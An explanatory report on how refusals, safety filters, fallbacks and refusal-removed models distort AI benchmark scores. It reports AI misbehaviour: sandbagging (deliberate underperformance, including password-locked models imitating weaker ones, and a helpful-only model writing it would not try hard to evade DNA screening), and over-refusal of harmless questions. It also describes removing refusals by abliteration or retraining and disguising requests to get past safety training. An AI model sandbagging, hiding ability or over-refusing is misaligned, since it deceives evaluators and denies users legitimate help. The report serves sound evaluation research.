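### Altered models that other people have published

Results are less clear when testers download altered models from third parties. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four original models with "uncensored" or abliterated copies on 30 small security tasks. The models worked as agents, reading files, running tools and writing up their findings over many steps. Each version did 150 runs, five per task.

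| Model | Original succeeded | Altered copy succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Google's Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

David and Gervais found no refusals in the records of the 31B runs, so refusals probably don't explain most of the difference in the first row. The original model read the right files but named the right parts of the program in its report less often than the altered model did. When told that the work was authorised, it still succeeded in none of 50 runs on a smaller set of tasks. The altered Gemma models also did much better on coding tasks unrelated to security. The publisher's changes seem to have affected general performance in this test setup.

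The altered Llama model got worse because it could no longer use the tools properly. Of its 150 runs, 124 were tool failures, compared with 35 for the original. A tester who had only the altered copy would have concluded that Llama 3.1 couldn't do any of the tasks. Qwen's score dropped so little that the change could be chance.

*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) tests the same idea on two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, comparing the original version of each with an abliterated one. Zabihi and Pelaseyed run the company Superagent, which paid for part of the work, and other companies gave credits for the rest. They used 120 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks and also CVE-Bench, in which a model must exploit real flaws in web applications. They kept 39 of the CVE-Bench flaws and tested each with and without a description of the flaw, for 78 tasks. Both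 versions of each model had the same test software and limits, and each tried every task once.

| Model and test | Tasks | Original solved | Altered solved | Only the original solved | Only the altered solved | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 | 6 | 3 | −3.8 (−12.8 to +3.8) |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 | 7 | 9 | +1.7 (−5.0 to +8.3) |
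| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 (−6.4 to +6.4) |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 | 6 | 20 | +11.7 (+3.3 to +20.0) |

Only the last row shows a clear difference. If the two GLM models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about 0.9% of the time. Zabihi and Pelaseyed multiplied this by four because they made four comparisons, and got 3.7%, below the usual 5% limit. If the altered model had tied on just one of the 20 tasks it won, the corrected figure would have been 5.9%, above the limit. In a further comparison, they let the DeepSeek models reason for longer on CVE-Bench, and the original won by 22 tasks to 14.

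The GLM result also reversed when other companies ran the models. On the same 120 CyberGym tasks, the original GLM solved 69 and the altered one solved 56. On the full set of 1,507 tasks, the original solved 812 and the altered one solved 632. The choice of tasks can't explain the reversal, but almost any other difference between the tests could. The other companies used different test software, limits and grading, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed could not confirm that those companies ran the same weights.

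The original GLM solved 22 tasks in one setup and 69 in the other. If both setups used the same model, switching setups changed the score by 47 tasks, more than three times the 14-task gain from altering the weights. A tester who wants to know what a model can do may learn more from a better setup than from a copy that doesn't refuse.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed compared the original and altered models in their own setup. Across all these comparisons, including some secondary ones, they found 41 tasks that the original failed and the altered copy solved. They identified no refusals among these failures. In 18 of them the original ran out of steps, in 22 the record shows no finish, and in one the model ended the task itself after 37 calls.

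This is weak evidence that refusals were absent. An AI model looked for them in excerpts chosen partly by searching for typical refusal phrases. For 296 of the 650 transcripts from original models, the excerpts included none of the tested model's own prose, so the AI model doing the check could easily have missed an unusually worded refusal.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also told the models that they were working in an isolated sandbox for an authorised defensive test. If refusals had been holding the original GLM back, this message should have raised its score, but both the original and the altered version fell from 23 solved tasks to 21. DeepSeek's original model rose from 17 to 24, which could be chance. They tried this only on CVE-Bench, where the altered GLM had shown no advantage. Using the same message on CyberGym would better test whether refusals explain the 14 extra tasks.

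### Training an open model for the worst case

Developers of earlier open models often judged the risk of misuse by how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this is the wrong test, because attackers can retrain an open model to stop refusing. They therefore simulated an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

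The researchers first removed refusals through further training. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on GPQA, a hard science test, so this step seems to have done little damage to its abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity.

Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, mostly because the model no longer refused and used a web browser better. The released model had often refused on only one of the four tests that OpenAI ran itself, Gryphon Free Response. Even after training aimed at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model still fell short of experts on a test of that skill.

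Cybersecurity scores barely changed. The released model had never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Training slightly raised the score on professional-level challenges, but the difference could be due to chance. On harder tests in simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it got hints. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

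OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat a helpful-only o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two were about level on average. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

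Removing refusals also let OpenAI compare two models fairly. OpenAI had cut the biology-related material in gpt-oss's early training by about half. To find out whether this had lowered the model's ability, it trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such cut, to stop refusing, and then compared them. They did about equally well in biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect.

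Part of the skill behind the final biology scores came from the extra training, so the scores don't measure what the released gpt-oss can do. They also aren't an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. An attacker could also try more often. The researchers estimate that 367 attempts per challenge would bring the success rate on professional challenges to 75%. Making that many attempts may be practical in private but would be hard to hide on a live system. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, later attackers can apply better methods to the same model.

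Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how capable other open models could become with the same training. Even without it, on most biology tests at least one of those models scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Both points give some support to OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little danger. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach a high level of danger.

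### Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5

Usually, only the developer of a closed model can make a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5, called "helpful-only", for much of its biological testing. Specialists tried to get dangerous help from it, teams used it to plan catastrophic attacks on paper, and Anthropic ran automated tests on it about known biological weapons. It scored 0.56 on VCT, a set of virology questions with images, compared with 0.221 for the average expert. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable.

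This version was a snapshot of the model from before the end of its training. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly compare the snapshot with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be "broadly similar". That is plausible, but the two models differed in how much training they had and in whether they refused, and either difference could change a score. Anthropic ran some other biology tests on the final model because those tests did not provoke refusals. Running them on the snapshot too would have shown how close the two models were.

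The helpful-only version was also still reluctant at times. Anthropic had Mythos Preview read 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a set level. Eight of the nine came from the helpful-only version's 1,700 biology transcripts. In six, the model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper effort. In the other two, where the task was to design DNA that would get past manufacturers' safety screening, it wrote that it would not try too hard to evade it.

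Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small, partly because the hesitation did not seem to turn into refusals or materially worse work. The check found hesitation in eight of 1,700 transcripts, or under 0.5%, which supports this. But it could find hesitation only if the model wrote it down or its answer looked suspicious. The answers in the two DNA cases are hard to judge because designs that evade screening better are also harder to assemble, and Anthropic notes that models make similar compromises simply to complete the task.

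The score of 0.77 on one of the virology tasks raises a similar problem, since Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points. A model that was holding back might also skip steps, although the clearest cases of hesitation came from the DNA-screening test.

Anthropic also argues that the helpful-only version readily pointed out weaknesses in its own work, so an expert would have noticed any hesitation and overcome it. This is a good argument for tests in which a person can ask again, but it does not apply to the automated tests, where nobody was there to do so.

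Anthropic says that several of its most important results came from tasks that are not very harmful in themselves, including an exercise in protecting crops, so the model was unlikely to hold back on them. Whether it held back matters more for some decisions than for others. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and protects it accordingly, so a higher score would not have changed that decision.

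The harder decision was whether Mythos 5 could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic decided that it could not, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It based the decision partly on the model's weakness at producing new ideas, which appeared both in tests of the helpful-only version and in the crop exercise, which used the final model. Holding back is therefore probably not the main reason for the weakness. Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable, though the exact scores are less certain.

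Anthropic also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of how the helpful-only version behaved. Much like the final model, it rarely did anything harmful without being asked. One of the largest changes was that its actions matched its stated views less well. The training had removed most of its refusals, and it would help with a harmful request even after recognising that an AI should not.

### Sandbagging

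Even with refusals removed, a model that still judges a request to be wrong could sandbag, meaning that it does the work badly on purpose. Refusals lower the attempt rate, whereas a sandbagging model attempts every item and deliberately gets some wrong, which lowers its conditional accuracy (its accuracy on the items it attempts). Its low score can then be mistaken for a lack of ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. The first team trained two models to do worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let it check how much ability each was hiding. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as using too many double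 negatives, to confuse the second team.

The investigators read transcripts, tried different prompts and used detectors to examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. One of the sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Anthropic's check of its transcripts would probably miss a model that underperformed in this way. There is no sign that Mythos 5 did so, and Taylor and colleagues had trained their models specifically to deceive.

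The investigators then trained the models to stop refusing. Refusals fell to almost zero, but the hidden ability did not return, and scores on most tests went down. Earlier studies had recovered hidden ability this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training material much closer to the tests. They also warn that making a helpful-only version could itself teach a model to underperform quietly if the training targets only open refusals.

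Training on tasks like those in the test worked much better. A single correct worked example restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the tests where they had been underperforming. But the method could also add ability. One model had been scoring 13 points below its ability on a set of hacking challenges, and the training raised its score by about 35. A normal model gained ten points on a science test. An increase after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, though a tester who only wants to know what the model could do may not need to know why the score rose.

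These models may have been easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines whether a model could also resist the training by hiding its abilities when it recognises that testers are trying to bring them out.

### Who can reach the ability

A regulator deciding whether the public may use Fable 5 might read that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on VCT. That score came from a helpful-only version with no filters, so a regulator who relied on it would overestimate what the public can now get from Fable 5 with its safeguards in place.

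A refusal-ablated score can also be too low, as it was for the altered Llama model. A regulator with scores for both the original and the altered version should usually treat the higher one as the minimum estimate of ability. For the models David and Gervais tested, this means using the altered version's score for Gemma and the original's for Qwen and Llama. The higher of two uncertain scores will sometimes be too high by chance, but a regulator has more to lose from underrating a dangerous model than from overrating one.

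A security team can't buy the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Even an approved partner gets the ordinary version, which may refuse some of the work. A team can download an altered open model, but the comparisons by Zabihi and Pelaseyed give little reason to expect better results. Using an altered model may also bring new risks. David and Gervais found that the altered Gemma 26B broke the test's safety rules in 5.3% of its runs, and the altered Llama in 3.3%.

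A score for a version of the model that does not refuse is of practical interest even if nobody can use that version, because outsiders can obtain a model's weights. The developer of an open model such as gpt-oss publishes the weights, and anyone with enough skill can remove the refusals. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same, and the filters on the company's servers would no longer apply. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such attackers are currently prioritizing this.

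The weight that a regulator should give to the score depends on how likely it is that someone will get past the safeguards. Take the invented numbers from the first section, where releasing a harmless model is worth 5 units and releasing a dangerous one costs 30. Suppose a model is dangerous only without its safeguards, and p is the probability that releasing it lets someone get past them. The expected value of release is

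5(1 − p) − 30p = 5 − 35p

Release is worthwhile only if p is below one in seven. For an open model, p is close to 1, so the decision should depend mostly on the refusal-ablated score. For a closed model, p depends on how well the refusals and filters withstand attack. Blocking release would not prevent theft of the weights, so a high refusal-ablated score is also a reason to require the company to guard them well, whether or not it releases the model.

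## Scoring only the questions the model answers

Most outside testers cannot get a version of Fable 5 that doesn't refuse, so they have to work with the public product's answers and a list of the questions it did not answer. They can calculate its conditional accuracy, which is its accuracy on the questions it answered, and use that to estimate how well it would do on the whole test.

The estimate can be wrong by a predictable amount. Let a be the attempt rate, p₁ the model's accuracy on the items it tried, and p₀ the accuracy it would have had on the items it refused. If it had tried everything, its score would have been

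ability = a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₀

Conditional accuracy is p₁, so it differs from the model's ability by

p₁ − ability = (1 − a)(p₁ − p₀)

The error is zero if the model refuses nothing, or if it would do equally well on the items it refused and the items it tried. But nobody can measure p₀, the model's accuracy on the refused items, without getting it to answer them.

### Conditional accuracy in tests of factual knowledge

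Testers already used conditional accuracy for factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer should say so. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from 2024, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It reports conditional accuracy as "correct given attempted".

On its own, this measure rewards extreme caution, since a model that answers one question in a thousand and gets it right scores 100%. SimpleQA therefore also combines it with the share of all questions answered correctly, using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. For N questions, T attempts and R correct answers, the combined score is

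F = 2R / (N + T)

Each further attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top. If a model has an F of 60%, answering another question raises its F on average when it has more than a 30% chance of being right, so F still rewards a good deal of guessing. AA-Omniscience, a newer knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, discourages guessing more strongly by subtracting a point for each wrong answer. Declining to answer doesn't change the score, so a guess raises it on average only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

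These scoring rules assume that a model leaves a question blank because it doesn't know the answer. But a provider's filter blocks questions because of their topic, even if the model knows the answer. If testers counted blocked questions as blank, a filter that happened to block questions the model would have got wrong would raise the model's AA-Omniscience score. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, so a flagged question could still get a right or wrong answer.

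### The GPQA Diamond result

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% for the model, with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

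Neither figure is the conditional accuracy, but together they give a range for it if both come from the same run. This seems likely, because Vals AI later calculated the second kind of score for Fable 5.1 by recounting fallback answers as failures. The calculation has five steps:

1. Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, since the lower score gives credit for nothing else.
2. The fallback raised the score to 93.18%, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered another 37.62% of the questions. Fable 5 must have refused at least that many.
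3. The remaining 6.82% got a wrong answer from one of the two models. If all the wrong answers were Fable 5's, it refused 37.62% of the questions. If they were all Opus 4.8's, it refused 37.62 + 6.82 = 44.44%.
4. Fable 5 therefore tried between 55.56% and 62.38% of the questions.
5. Its conditional accuracy was between 55.56 / 62.38 = 89.1% and 55.56 / 55.56 = 100%.

Even 89.1% is far better than a reader would expect from a model ranked 94th. A research group that chose by the lower score would reject a model that got about nine in ten or more of its attempted questions right. The lower score is still useful to someone who needs answers on all these subjects and plans to use the API without a fallback.

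Fable 5's place in the range depends on how well Opus 4.8 did on the refused questions. The total is fixed, so Fable 5's score is lower if Opus 4.8 did better on them.

| Opus 4.8's accuracy on refused questions | Share of questions refused | Fable 5's conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 84.7% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 90.0% | 41.8% | 95.5% |
| 93.2% | 40.4% | 93.2% |
| 100% | 37.6% | 89.1% |

Vals AI could replace the range with a single number by publishing how many questions Fable 5 refused.

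Sometimes a tester knows the refusal rate but has only the score that includes fallback answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored 53% with Opus 4.8's fallback answers included. Opus 4.8 could have got anywhere from none to all of the refused questions right, so Fable 5's own correct answers made up between 44% and 53% of the test. Fable 5 tried 91% of the questions, so its conditional accuracy was between 48.4% and 58.2%. This range is almost as wide as the one for GPQA Diamond, even though Fable 5 refused far fewer questions.

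### Which questions are missing

A conditional accuracy of 89% or more describes only the questions that got past the filters, and those questions are not a random sample. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested this with 120 harmless questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. It sent the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but Fable 5's filters blocked 43.

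| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The filters blocked school biology more often than virology, which seconds0 emphasises, but there were too few questions for this to be strong evidence. If both subjects had the same block rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 10% of the time. The gap between school biology and mathematics is much too large to be chance. The rates probably describe the filters before Anthropic loosened them for biology in August.

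Here the filters removed every question in high-school biology, which should be among the easier subjects for a strong model. That makes the remaining test harder, so the model's conditional accuracy could be too low. People often assume it is too high, because they expect the model to have skipped the hard questions. A tester has to check which questions are missing before deciding whether conditional accuracy is too high or too low.

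On GPQA Diamond, the unanswered questions cannot all be biology, because only 19 of the 198 are. If the filters stopped every biology question and none of the 86 physics questions, they must have stopped between 60% and 74% of the 93 chemistry questions to reach the refusal rate above. This split is a guess, but it fits the 9 refusals out of 15 that seconds0 found for college chemistry. Physics would then make up at least 70% of the questions Fable 5 answered, compared with 43% of the full test. The conditional accuracy would mostly measure physics, which would mislead a chemist who read it as a general science score.

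### How refusals can put the weaker model ahead

Uneven refusals can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard items. Model X attempts every item. Model Y is slightly worse at both kinds, but refuses 40 of the hard ones. If only answered items are scored, Y can rank above X because 50 of the 60 items it answers are easy.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy items | 90% | 85% |
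| Accuracy on hard items | 30% | 25% |
| Items tried | 50 easy, 50 hard | 50 easy, 10 hard |
| Correct answers | 45 + 15 = 60 | 42.5 + 2.5 = 45 |
| Conditional accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Score with refusals as failures | 60% | 45% |
| Score if it had tried everything | 60% | 55% |

Model Y leads by 15 points on conditional accuracy even though it is worse at everything. It refused 40% of the items and would have scored 25% on them, so by the error formula its conditional accuracy of 75% is too high by 0.4 × (75 − 25) = 20 points. Counting refusals as failures correctly puts Model X first, but overstates its lead as 15 points when the true lead is 5.

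A better method is to compare the models only on items both tried. On the 60 shared items, Model X gets 45 + 3 = 48 right, or 80%, against 75% for Model Y. This gives the correct order and, in this example, the correct gap.

Comparing the models on shared items works here because Model X leads by five points on both kinds of item. Suppose Model Y could solve 60% of hard items but still refused 40 of them. On the shared items it would get 42.5 + 6 = 48.5 right, or 81%, almost the same as Model X. If it answered every item, it would score 72.5% and lead by 12.5 points. A regulator who looked only at the shared items would miss that Model Y is much more capable.

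Adding more models also shrinks the shared set. If ten models each independently refused a random tenth of a test, only about 35% of the items would be left. On a dual-use benchmark, those are the items that no company's filter flagged as risky. A customer can still use them to compare models for everyday work, but the comparison leaves out the dangerous skills the benchmark was meant to test.

### What bounds can show

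Testers can instead report a range for the model's ability on the full test, from its score if it would fail every refused item to its score if it would solve them all. For Model Y in its original form, the range is 45% to 85%. This includes its true score of 55% but also Model X's 60%, so testers can't tell from the range which model is better.

An extra assumption can narrow the range. If Model Y would do no better on the hard items it refused than on the hard items it tried, its score on the full test would be at most 55%, putting it behind Model X. However, it tried only ten hard items, so its 25% on them has a standard error of about 14 points. The assumption could also be wrong if the filter stopped the hard items that Model Y was best at.

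Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate these figures for a real model. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and reported how many tasks they helped with. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts and treat every task with fallback help as one that Fable 5.1 did not try.

| Test | Tasks with fallback help | Score with fallback | Score with fallback as failure | Conditional accuracy | Range for Fable 5.1's ability |
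|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

The range for Terminal-Bench is narrow enough to use. The range for SRE Bench is so wide that it gives almost no information about how capable Fable 5.1 is, and a reader could choose between three very different scores. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (41.8%), while 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback help succeeded (16.4%). The rates may differ because the flagged tasks were harder or because the fallback models were weaker.

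Vals AI could separate these explanations by running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks. If Opus 5 also did much worse on the tasks that Fable 5.1's filters flagged, those tasks would probably be harder. If it did about equally well on the flagged and unflagged tasks, the conditional accuracy of 41.8% would be a better guide to what Fable 5.1 could do on the whole test.

Fallbacks also affected work far from what the filters target. On Legal Research Bench, counting tasks that used a fallback as failures lowered the score from 55.29% to 54.33%, a small difference for a lawyer choosing a model.

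### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone in *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long professional tasks built from projects that experts had already completed. In one task, the model inspects chest X-rays and decides which of two readers marked a collapsed area of lung more accurately. The models work on virtual computers with professional software and pass a task only by earning full credit.

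Fable 5, running in Claude Code, passed 22.0% of the tasks overall. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* breaks this down into 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those that its filters diverted to Opus 4.8. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. These numbers don't fit together. With 35% of tasks diverted, the overall pass rate should be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

A score of 22.0% is possible only if about 15% of the tasks were diverted. Rounding could move this share to between 13% and 18%, still far below 35%. Including tasks that ended with no answer would increase the mismatch, since they would score zero and lower the total.

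The figures probably count different things. For example, the 35% might include every task with at least one flagged request, while the 17.6% covers only tasks on which Opus 4.8 did much of the work. They could also come from different sets of runs. A developer who used the 35% to predict how often Fable 5 would switch models would probably overestimate, since the pass rates suggest about one task in seven instead of one in three.

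The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% is also weak evidence that the fallback did worse. The main results cover 152 public tasks, and 15% of those is about 23 tasks, of which about four passed. One more success would have raised the 17.6% pass rate by about four points.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex tool, passed 24.0% of the full set and apparently 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, so the diverted tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the rest. This suggests that excluding them did little to distort Fable 5's score of 22.8%, though they could still have been unusually hard or easy for Fable 5 in particular. GPT-5.5 led by one percentage point on the tasks both models did themselves, far too small a difference to rank them.

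### Telling refusals from other failures

All these calculations depend on an accurate count of refusals. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun et al.) gives a run zero if it produces no output, whatever the reason. This rule prevents a missing file from crashing the marking software, but a zero alone doesn't show whether the model refused, ran out of time or did the work badly.

Sun and colleagues stopped each run after five hours and scored whatever files the model had produced by then. About 3.8% of runs reached the limit. The rate was 6.4% on the hardest tasks, roughly twice the rate on easier ones, so leaving out timeouts would disproportionately remove hard tasks. Claude Code's timed-out runs averaged 22.0 points out of 100, and its other runs averaged 40.1. Leaving out the timeouts would have raised its average by only 0.8 points, but the effect would be larger with a slower model.

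Classifying failed runs by cause may not reveal refusals either. Sun and colleagues had AI models sort Opus 4.7's failures into types such as gaps in knowledge, programming errors and abandoned work, but they had no type for refusals. A refused task could therefore end up under "incomplete or abandoned", which accounted for 17% of the failures they classified.

Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, counted policy blocks separately from other failures. On 200 tasks that involved repairing real vulnerabilities, Fable 5 scored 59.8% for working code and 19.0% for security. It had a record number of timeouts but no policy blocks. Without separate counts, a reader who knew about Fable 5's cyber filters might have blamed them for the result. The absence of blocks is also useful in itself, because a defender would want the filters to allow this kind of repair work.

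How a block is reported depends on the software. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a block as a normal response, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually a policy category. A testing program that checks only for errors would treat this response as an answer and probably mark it wrong, which would make the score too low. In Claude Code, seconds0 received the same kind of block as an error. A program that discards errors as technical faults would leave out the question and report conditional accuracy without labeling it as such.

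Testing software can record why a question went unanswered. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores classifier refusals separately, with the policy category if there is one. The category field can be empty when a block fits no named category, so testers should count the refusals directly instead of adding up the categories. A model that declines in its own words may produce an ordinary reply with no such label. To find those refusals, someone has to read the replies or have another model do it.

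Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. On several of the biology benchmarks run by the software company LatchBio, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had started the analysis, typically after four commands. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's filters flagged all but three of the 410 runs partway through. If starting a task counts as an attempt, the attempt rate there could be as high as 100%. If the model has to finish without being stopped, the rate is 0.7%, and conditional accuracy depends on three runs. The broader definition gives a larger sample, but many of the low scores would result from when the filter interrupted the run.

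### Safeguards that leave no trace

When Anthropic released Fable 5, one of the model's safeguards would have made an accurate count impossible. According to the original system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a small amount of extra training, rather than by switching to another model. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but a user could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

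Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is negligible for most users, but could be a large share of the requests from those it targeted. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of all organisations and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. They may well be heavier users, which would make the share smaller. A benchmark of AI research tasks would consist largely of the requests that the safeguard was designed to catch.

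After what Mowshowitz describes as a massive negative reaction, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. It apologised, called the hidden approach "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests did. The change log in Anthropic's revised system card records the switch to a fallback.

Suppose a test has 100 AI research tasks and the model can solve 80% of them. A hidden safeguard affects 20 of the tasks and lowers the model's success rate on those to 30%. The model appears to attempt every task and gets 64 + 6 = 70 right. Because its attempt rate is 100%, the upper and lower bounds are both 70%, and a tester would have no reason to suspect that the true figure is 80%. From the outside, this looks the same as sandbagging, although the company caused it, not the model.

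Now suppose a visible filter is less precise and stops 30 tasks. The model solves 56 of the other 70, so its conditional accuracy is 80%. The range for its ability is 56% to 86%, which includes the true figure, so the tester gets a more accurate result despite losing more tasks.

Anthropic preferred the hidden version because people can test a visible filter repeatedly to learn what gets past it, so the company has to make a visible filter broader and accept more false alarms. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but argues that the secrecy would do more harm than the extra false alarms, because many more users would worry about hidden interference than would experience it.

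Secrecy is also a problem for people who track how well AI can do AI research. In September, Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on its RSI Index, five tasks in which a model does language-model research and development on its own. It came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10%. If a hidden safeguard had been active, an outsider could not have known how much higher the score might have been without it. A regulator who relied on the score could have underestimated how close AI systems were to automating their own development.

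Outsiders could not check Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% either. Mowshowitz notes that many people on Twitter were confident the true rate was much higher. With visible fallbacks, users can at least count how often the safeguard affects their own requests.

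## Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

In the tests so far, refusals mostly got in the way of measuring ability. Other tests measure the refusals themselves. Testers send a model harmful requests and publish the share it refuses. A high share can mislead, because a model that refused every request, even one for a recipe, would score 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces the company's new safety ranking, gives this as the reason for testing harmless requests as well.

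Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how much a test can miss without harmless requests. They disguised the text of harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes, a common way of trying to get past a model's safety training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused 91%, so Llama looked slightly safer. But Llama also refused 99% of the disguised harmless requests, while Qwen refused 30%. In ordinary text, Llama had refused 92% of the harmful requests and only 10% of the harmless ones, so it could tell them apart when they weren't disguised.

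The best harmless requests for this purpose are paired benign prompts, which testers build to resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses one commits an over-refusal, meaning that it turns down a legitimate request. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, combines the two rates:

J = h − b

J is h − b, where h is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and b is the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything has a J of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses nothing. A negative J means the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Llama's J was 0.82 when the requests were in ordinary text. When they were disguised, Llama's J was 0 and Qwen's was 0.61.

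If every harmful request has its own harmless partner, testers can also count what happens to each pair. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs:

| What the model refuses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both requests | 50 |
| Only the harmful request | 40 |
| Only the harmless request | 5 |
| Neither request | 5 |

The model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 55% of the harmless ones, so J is 0.35. Subtracting the third row from the second and dividing by 100 gives the same figure. Pairs in which the model treats both requests the same way cancel out.

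### From alarming words to matched requests

*XSTest* (2023) introduced the first test devoted to over-refusal, with 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, one version of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain, and its response described the question as "not meaningful". The paper attributes such refusals to models being too sensitive to certain words. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, the full set has 450 items because it also includes unsafe lookalikes. The lab now marks the test as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate good models.

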